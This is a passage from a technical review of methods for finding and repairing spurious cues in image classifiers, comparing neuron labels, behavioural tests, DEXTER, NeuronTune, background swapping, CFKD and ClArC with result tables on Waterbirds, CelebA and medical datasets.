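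The tools in the main experiment therefore made pictures from scratch that were meant to cause the wrong answer. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two of their own. For each method, a separate group of 100 people saw its pictures for all 12 trojans and picked each trigger from eight options. A tenth group saw the pictures from all nine methods together. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no single method got people above 50% on average. If those who didn't recognise a trigger guessed at random, a score of 50% would mean that about 43% had recognised it. People did slightly better when they saw all nine methods together, but the gain was not statistically significant. Nobody could reliably identify the style triggers.

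The participants in this test were not specialists and saw only generated pictures, which made it harder than an audit. It was easier in other ways, because they knew there was a trigger, had eight candidates to choose from, and faced associations that, as Casper and colleagues note, are probably stronger than most natural ones.

Casper and colleagues used the same technique to generate pictures that excite the output for the affected class and pictures that excite ten neurons in the layer before it. They doubled each neuron's activation in turn and chose the ten that raised the class score most. The neuron pictures helped people less than the output pictures did. The researchers suggest that several neurons together recognise a trigger, and that many of the neuron pictures show things unrelated to it.

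That result counts against auditing single neurons, because both sets of pictures came from the same networks with the same hidden cues. It is weaker evidence against neuron labels, because synthetic pictures of a neuron's preferred input are often hard to read, whereas labels usually come from real photographs. Participants also saw ten pictures of one output but only one picture for each of the ten neurons. A fairer comparison would show participants ten pictures, or a one-sentence description, for each neuron.

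### DEXTER: from the classifier to a written report

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025), whose labels for single neurons differed so much from LINE's, can also describe a whole class. It starts with an incomplete phrase such as "a picture of a …". A language model fills the gap with a word, Stable Diffusion draws the phrase, and the classifier scores the picture for the class under study. The whole chain is differentiable, so the system can calculate how to adjust the language model's input so that the next word raises the score. After 1,000 or more rounds, it keeps the word that worked best.

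This is almost a behavioural test, since it looks for inputs that produce a certain output, but it needs access to the weights to calculate those adjustments. It takes about ten minutes per class, or about a week for all of ImageNet if the classes run one after another.

For the Waterbirds classifier, DEXTER described "landbird" with the words "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard", and "waterbird" with "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor". These words all describe backgrounds rather than birds, which is the planted cue, and DEXTER found it without using any photographs from the dataset. For blond hair in CelebA, it found "woman", "person", "head" and "girl". Bias-to-Text found "man" for the same class because it describes pictures the classifier gets wrong, whereas DEXTER describes pictures the classifier assigns to the class.

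To test how useful the words were, Carnemolla et al. and Kim et al. used them with CLIP to sort the training pictures into groups, then retrained the classifier with a method that focuses on the group with the highest error. LADDER, a competing method, uses a language model to suggest possible biases from pictures the classifier is unsure about.

| Source of the groups | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
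|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 47.7% | 94.9% | 62.6% | 97.3% |
| LADDER | 89.2% | 89.8% | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| Bias-to-Text | 90.4% | 93.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| DEXTER | 91.3% | 91.7% | 90.5% | 92.0% |
| True group labels | 90.0% | 93.3% | 89.9% | 91.5% |

DEXTER has the best worst-group accuracy on CelebA and LADDER has the best on Waterbirds, but the gaps are small, and DEXTER's average accuracy on CelebA is 1.5 points below Bias-to-Text's. All three methods come close to or beat the result with true group labels. These two datasets are therefore too easy to be useful for ranking the methods, because any method that identifies "water" and "land" gets nearly all of the available gain.

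DEXTER is data-free only in its search for words. Sorting the pictures and retraining both use the dataset. Bias-to-Text also relied on some knowledge of the cue that was added by hand. Before they could sort the Waterbirds pictures, Kim and colleagues had to group "forest" and "bamboo" as land and "ocean" and "lake" as water, the two groups that the dataset is known for.

#### Reports on a biased face classifier

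Carnemolla and colleagues separately tested DEXTER's written reports on FairFaces, a collection of face photographs balanced across seven demographic groups. They trained two networks to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One network's training data had equal numbers of men and women, while the other's had more men than women in the younger class and more women than men in the older one. For each class, DEXTER generated 50 pictures that the network assigned to that class. A version of ChatGPT captioned the pictures, and a second copy used the captions to write a report that had to end with a verdict on whether the class was biased.

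All four verdicts were right, although the one on the biased network's younger class was only that it "may exhibit some bias". The reasons were less accurate. The report on the younger class began with skin tone and idealised facial features, neither of which the researchers had planted, and then mentioned a "slight focus" on men. The report on the older class listed women, but also youthful looks and light skin. The network may really use these extra cues, but they may equally come from Stable Diffusion, which generated the faces, or from the captioning prompt, which asked for ethnicity and age. An auditor who followed up every point would have spent much of the time on cues that the researchers had not planted.

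One hundred paid online workers were told which bias the network had, or that it had none, and asked whether the report identified this correctly. They rated the reports 4.0 out of 5 on average. These ratings show that people who know the answer recognise it in the report, but someone who didn't know might have suspected a skin-tone bias. Carnemolla and colleagues found the reports very similar to others that the same pipeline generated from training pictures, but the FairFaces test included no rival method.

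### Labels that choose the behavioural test

In practice an auditor would use both, taking a possible cue from the label and checking it with a behavioural test. For example, MILAN's "animals and vehicles" label led Hernandez and colleagues to their cut-and-paste test with the military vehicle. The label reduced the number of possible pastes from millions to a handful, whether or not "amphibian" was a wrong answer.

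Casper and colleagues' method, SNAFUE, chooses such pastes without labels. It computes artificial patches that push the network towards a chosen wrong answer, then searches a collection of natural pictures for those that produce similar activations inside the network. It pastes the best matches into other photographs and keeps those that fool the network most. SNAFUE automatically reproduced some of the copy-and-paste attacks that others had found by hand. It can try many more pastes than a person working from labels, though a label also gives a reason why a paste might work.

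Carnemolla and colleagues ran a similar check on DEXTER's reports for 30 ImageNet classes. They took the most prominent visual cue from each report, added it to the prompt "a picture of a" plus the class name, and generated 100 pictures with and without it. On average, adding the cue raised the share that a robust ResNet-50 recognised from 65% to 81%. The share rose in 20 classes, stayed the same in seven and fell in three. For "puck" it rose from 0% to 79%. For "rifle" the cue was people in dark clothing, and the share fell by 17 points, so that part of the report was probably wrong. The check separates helpful cues from useless ones, but a person still has to decide which cues are core and which are spurious.

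An agent can also test a classifier's output without examining its neurons. Rott Shaham and colleagues gave MAIA the probability that a ResNet-152 assigns to one ImageNet class, told it the class name, and asked it to find settings that lower the probability or a type of object that the classifier prefers. MAIA generated and edited pictures as it does for a neuron. They describe the experiment as exploratory and say it found only broad kinds of failure. The experiment had no planted cue to score MAIA against, so it doesn't show how often MAIA would find a particular one.

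### A direct comparison

None of these studies compared auditors using neuron labels with auditors using a behavioural test on the same network with the same hidden cue. Adebayo and colleagues hid the cue but tested heatmaps, TCAV and influence functions. Casper and colleagues compared neurons with outputs, but through synthetic pictures. The MILAN and MAIA edits used labels on planted cues but were not compared with a behavioural method, while Bias-to-Text and DEXTER were compared with each other and with methods that use no neurons. Someone may have published the direct comparison elsewhere, but the results above can't replace it because the networks, cues and repairs all differ.

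Most of the parts for such an experiment exist. Adebayo's spurious score can confirm that a network relies on a planted cue. Li and colleagues built 130 models with known dependencies on visual attributes to test their agent, and these models could be reused.

The experimenters would have to plant cues that favour each approach. One version of the test set would include cows on beaches, where error keywords should do well. Another would show every cow on grass, where only labels or newly made pictures could help. The planted cues should include a blurred background, because a label is unlikely to name it and the explanations in Adebayo's study mostly failed on it. Some networks should have no planted cue, to measure false alarms.

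Auditors would then work with the labels, with a behavioural test, with both, or with the accuracy figures alone. They should name the suspected cue in their own words, because a list of eight options would give away most of the answer. The experimenters would record how many auditors found the cue, how many harmless features they reported and how long they took. They would also apply the same repair method to whatever each auditor reported and measure the worst-group accuracy, so that a vague answer like "scenery" is scored by how well the repair works.

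With 100 people per method, as in the trojan study, a difference between 30% and 50% would be about three standard errors, which is enough to rely on. A difference of five points would be too small to distinguish from chance. The number of networks matters as much as the number of people, because if all 100 people audit the same classifier, the results mostly reflect how obvious its one cue is.

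## Repairs that need no neuron labels

A company that only wants its cow classifier to stop failing on beaches may not care which neurons respond to grass. In the dog-breed experiment, a last layer refitted on 320 balanced pictures did about as well as one built on the neurons MAIA chose, or better. Several other repairs also score high on the standard benchmarks without neuron labels. Each needs something else, often the same knowledge of the spurious cue that a label would have supplied.

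### Refitting the last layer on balanced pictures

Polina Kirichenko and colleagues proposed the simplest of these repairs, Deep Feature Reweighting, in 2023. They assume that a network trained on biased pictures usually learns the core features too, but that its last layer gives the spurious ones too much weight. As Delzer and Bender (2026) describe the repair in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, the engineer takes an ordinarily trained network, assembles a balanced set with equally many pictures from every group, and retrains only the last layer on that set. Grass doesn't predict "cow" in the balanced set, so a large weight on grass neurons no longer helps the layer classify the pictures.

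Kirichenko and colleagues used a balanced set a quarter the size of the training set, and they recommend building it from pictures the network has not trained on. Their results were similar to those of Group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that takes more computation. Group DRO trains the whole network and gives extra weight to the groups where its loss is highest.

The smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. A collection with eight pictures of cows on beaches allows eight pictures per group, or 32 across four groups if it also includes camels. The repair also needs group labels, so someone must already suspect that beaches are a spurious feature.

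### NeuronTune: flagging neurons without naming them

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, look for the affected neurons using only class labels and the network's own mistakes. They run held-out pictures through the network and give each last-layer neuron i a score for each class y:

δ(i, y) = median activation on pictures of y that the network gets wrong − median activation on pictures of y that it gets right.

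A positive score means that the neuron fires more when the network fails. Suppose the invented classifier also has a camel class, and most camels stand on sand. The sand neuron's score for "cow" is positive because it fires on the beach cows that the network gets wrong and not on the pasture cows that it gets right. The grass neuron's score for "cow" is negative, so it looks like a good cow neuron. But its score for "camel" is positive, because the network misclassifies the few camels that stand on grass. NeuronTune therefore flags a neuron if its score is positive for any class.

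It then sets the flagged neurons to zero, retrains the last layer on the original training images in class-balanced batches, and repeats the two steps. Without group labels to pick the best version, Zheng and colleagues keep the one with the largest sum of |δ| over all neurons and classes.

This raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 92.2% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 83.1% on the CelebA hair-colour task. The same retraining without setting the flagged neurons to zero reached 82.7% on Waterbirds but only 53.9% on CelebA, so most of the CelebA gain came from zeroing those neurons. Weakening the neurons instead of zeroing them did not work. On CelebA, multiplying their activations by 0.2 left worst-group accuracy at 71.5%, slightly below the 73.0% without suppression, probably because the new last layer can make up for weaker inputs with larger weights.

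NeuronTune needs mistakes on pictures that the network hasn't memorised. When Zheng and colleagues flagged neurons on the training pictures, the score fell to 78.0% on Waterbirds and 58.5% on CelebA. Because NeuronTune uses medians, a cue also has to appear in a large share of a class's errors. If only three of 33 misclassified cows stand on a beach, the sand neuron's median hardly changes and NeuronTune would probably miss it.

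Zheng and colleagues support the method with a simplified linear model, which also shows why ordinary training favours the spurious feature. Let p be the share of training examples in which the spurious signal agrees with the class, and let a and b be the variances of the noise in the core and spurious signals. Training then gives the two signals these weights:

core: [(2 − 2p)a + b] / (a + b)

spurious: (2p − 1)a / (a + b)

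An unbiased model would have a core weight of 1 and a spurious weight of 0. If p is 0.95 and the core signal is ten times as noisy as the spurious one (a = 10, b = 1), the weights are 0.18 and 0.82. Zheng and colleagues prove that NeuronTune brings the model closer to the unbiased one, but in their proof only the core weight improves and the spurious weight does not change. The guarantee is therefore of little use to an auditor who needs to certify that a classifier ignores grass.

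Pooling the flags over all classes is also risky, because a neuron that is biased for one class can be a core neuron for another. Zheng and colleagues argue that this can't happen in a well-defined task, but it does in ImageNet, as the car-wheel class showed. The score can also mistake a real resemblance between classes for a spurious cue. If most of the misclassified cows are zebus, which have humps, NeuronTune would flag a hump neuron that the camel class needs.

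### Swapping the backgrounds

NeuronTune has nothing to work with if every cow in the collection stands on grass and the network gets them all right. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, make the missing pictures instead:

1. People mark which patches of a coarse grid contain the object, on a few hundred pictures. Waterbirds needed 287. A small network learns from these and marks the rest of the training set.
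2. An infilling model paints over the hole that the object leaves in each background.
3. During training, the program pastes each object, resized, shifted and rotated, onto a background taken from a randomly chosen class.

Choosing backgrounds by class avoids group labels. A cow ends up on a camel's background half the time, and that is usually sand.

The best evidence for background swapping comes from a version of Waterbirds without any mismatched training pictures. Worst-group accuracy was 33.4% with ordinary training, 27.6% with Group DRO and 15.1% with last-layer retraining, because there was nothing to balance. The best competing method, which uses exact outlines of every bird, reached 79.1%, and background swapping scored 13.1 points higher.

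Roder and Schweighofer also tested how careful the preparation has to be. Filling the hole with the picture's average colour instead of a generated background lowered accuracy by only about two points. Marking too many patches as bird did little harm, but accuracy fell sharply when they marked only the patches that a bird filled completely, probably because pieces of wing and tail stay in the background and end up with it in the wrong class.

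The method is less useful when the training data already break the correlation. On the easiest version of the Spawrious dog pictures, its worst-group accuracy was 88.9%, against 89.1% for ordinary training. The method also relies on the untested assumption that the background is irrelevant. It can't help with a cue on the object itself, such as the gender visible in CelebA faces.

### Counterfactual pictures and a teacher

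In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) generate new pictures without choosing in advance what to vary. Their method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), uses a generator to change a picture as little as possible until the classifier's prediction changes. If the classifier relies on grass, the generator may turn a pasture into sand and leave the cow alone. A teacher then compares the two pictures. If the teacher still sees a cow, CFKD adds the new picture to the training data with the label "cow" and retrains the classifier. If the cow has become a camel, the picture is no use for the repair.

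Feedback accuracy is the share of altered pictures in which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. Bender and colleagues use it to decide when to stop, because ordinary validation pictures usually contain the same spurious correlation as the training pictures.

The teacher can be a person, but most of the experiments used an "oracle", a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation. An auditor with such data could retrain the classifier on them directly, so the oracle serves only as a substitute for a human expert. Bender and colleagues also tested human teachers, on a simple synthetic task with a weaker correlation. The human feedback improved the classifier, though less than the oracle's did. Feedback from a teacher who answered at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

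Real pictures would take longer to judge. Delzer and Bender generated four altered copies of each of 1,000 pictures, and a person spending five seconds on each copy would need about five and a half hours to judge them all.

The choice of generator matters as much as the choice of teacher. In one task, the classifier had to judge the brightness of a small square, and the background's brightness was a spurious cue. The generator that Bender and colleagues chose raised average accuracy over the four groups from 51.1% to 94.5%, while two older generators left it at 51.1%. On tissue images, one of these older generators lowered average accuracy from 55.3% to 48.4%.

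### The 2026 reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender compared last-layer retraining, Group DRO and CFKD with two methods from a family called ClArC. Both ClArC methods compare activations on pictures of one class with and without the cue, which gives a direction v for the cue. P-ClArC inserts a step into the network that replaces the activations a with

(I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz,

where z is the average activation of pictures without the cue and I is the identity matrix. The later layers then receive the same cue-free amount of v for every picture. RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty on how strongly its output responds to changes along v.

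The five datasets are the squares, two tasks on CelebA faces, and two on microscope images. In the first CelebA task, the network detects smiles, and the cue is the opacity of a watermark. In the second, it detects blond hair, and the cue is gender. Camelyon17 shows tissue with or without cancer from two hospitals whose images differ in tint. The other microscope dataset shows ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, and the cue is size.

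Each dataset except the follicles has two versions of 1,000 pictures. In the symmetric version, the cue matches the class in 98% of the pictures of both classes. In the asymmetric version, the cue is tied to only one class. A minority group has eight training pictures and two validation pictures. Every repair started from the same ResNet-18, which Delzer and Bender had trained from scratch on the biased pictures. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with correct group labels given to the methods that need them. The means in the last row are calculated from the rows above.

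| Dataset | No repair | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
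| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| Mean | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

CFKD has the highest mean, but it came first in only four of the nine rows and lowered worst-group accuracy on asymmetric Camelyon17. It came first in six rows on average group accuracy, which Delzer and Bender treat as their main measure.

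The study's setup puts last-layer retraining at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender took the balanced set from pictures that the network had already trained on, which Kirichenko and colleagues advise against. In most cases that set had 32 pictures, and the network already classified them all correctly, so the last layer had almost nothing to learn from. On the follicles, with 93 pictures per group, last-layer retraining gave the best result of any method.

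A minority group with two validation pictures can only have a validation accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender found that this made it very hard to choose good settings, and that the setting that did best on the validation pictures sometimes did poorly on the test pictures.

#### Finding the group labels

Every repair in the study except CFKD needs group labels. Delzer and Bender tried to produce them with SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps, and got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they outlined the clusters by hand. In the symmetric smiling task, only 20% of the 30 pictures SpRAy put into one minority group belonged there. For gender, it never produced usable labels.

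CFKD's exemption is a smaller advantage than it appears, because its oracle learned from a version of the data with equal groups. Delzer and Bender also helped develop CFKD, so their study is not an independent check of it. Some of the numbers are not very stable either. On symmetric Camelyon17, last-layer retraining had an average group accuracy of 71.9% in the 2025 paper and 63.2% in the 2026 study, although the uncorrected network scored 55.3% in both.

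### Requirements and scores side by side

| Repair | Knowledge of the cue | Other requirements | Part retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | Group labels for the balanced set | Pictures from every group | Last layer |
| Group DRO | Group labels for all training pictures | Pictures from every group | Whole network |
| P-ClArC and RR-ClArC | Notes on which pictures have the cue | Pictures of one class with and without it | Later layers, or more |
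| NeuronTune | None | Enough mistakes on held-out pictures | Last layer |
| Background swapping | A decision that the background is irrelevant | Rough outlines on a few hundred pictures | Whole network |
| CFKD | None | A good generator and a teacher | Last layer or whole network |
| MAIA's choice of neurons | A hint that some neurons are spurious | A good generator and an agent | Last layer |
| Removing labelled CLIP directions | The kind of cue to look for | Labels for the directions | None |

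The next table gives worst-group accuracy on the two benchmarks these papers share. Scores from different rows of the first column are not directly comparable.

| Source | Repair | Waterbirds | CelebA hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | None | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Last-layer retraining | 92.4% | 87.0% |
| Zheng and colleagues | NeuronTune | 92.2% | 83.1% |
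| Zheng and colleagues | NeuronTune, last layer refitted on held-out pictures | 92.5% | 87.3% |
| Roder and Schweighofer | None | 74.9% | – |
| Roder and Schweighofer | Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | – |
| Roder and Schweighofer | Background swapping | over 92.7% | – |
| Delzer and Bender, symmetric version | None | – | 38.2% |
| Delzer and Bender, symmetric version | Last-layer retraining | – | 35.8% |
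| Delzer and Bender, symmetric version | CFKD | – | 52.1% |

On Waterbirds, the results for last-layer retraining differ by 1.7 points between two papers that both started from a pretrained ResNet-50, so a lead of a point or two for one method over another means little. On CelebA, last-layer retraining gained about 40 points in one paper and lost 2.4 in another, which used 1,000 pictures, a much stronger correlation and a network trained from scratch. Delzer and Bender add that earlier papers often tuned their methods on validation sets with plenty of minority pictures, which a hospital with little data wouldn't have.

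Edits guided by text labels raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to only 70–73%, but the comparison is unfair to them because they started from about 48%, with a model that had not been trained to recognise these birds.

### Reasons to name the cue anyway

An engineer with enough pictures has little reason to label neurons if only scores matter. NeuronTune matches the scores of a method that needs group labels while retraining only one layer. Labels can also be wrong, and even correct labels don't guarantee a repair. In the melanoma audit, pruning the labelled neurons barely helped.

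Computing these scores, however, requires someone to have identified the spurious cue. Zheng and colleagues could report 92.2% on Waterbirds only because Sagawa and colleagues had already decided that the background was the cue and sorted the test images by it. If the cue were unknown, NeuronTune would still flag some neurons and retrain the last layer, but its user could not tell which groups had improved, if any.

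A repair that doesn't identify the spurious feature also fixes only one network. The biased pictures remain, and the next classifier trained on them will probably learn the same shortcut. Someone who knows that the cue is grass can collect pictures of cows on beaches, warn other users of the dataset and test other networks for the same shortcut. CFKD provides some of this knowledge when a person acts as the teacher, because they see which part of the picture keeps changing.

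Sometimes naming the spurious feature is enough for a partial repair. Roder and Schweighofer asked Qwen3-VL, a general model that takes images and text, to classify the Waterbirds images and ignore the background. It reached 70.6% accuracy on the worst group with no training on the dataset, and did much worse without the instruction to ignore the background.

Delzer and Bender also found two unplanned cues. In Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped some images by a black bar that appeared in only one class. In the blond-hair task, it grouped faces by background colour. They could describe both cues after looking at the clusters, but without group labels they could not measure how any of the five repairs affected either cue.
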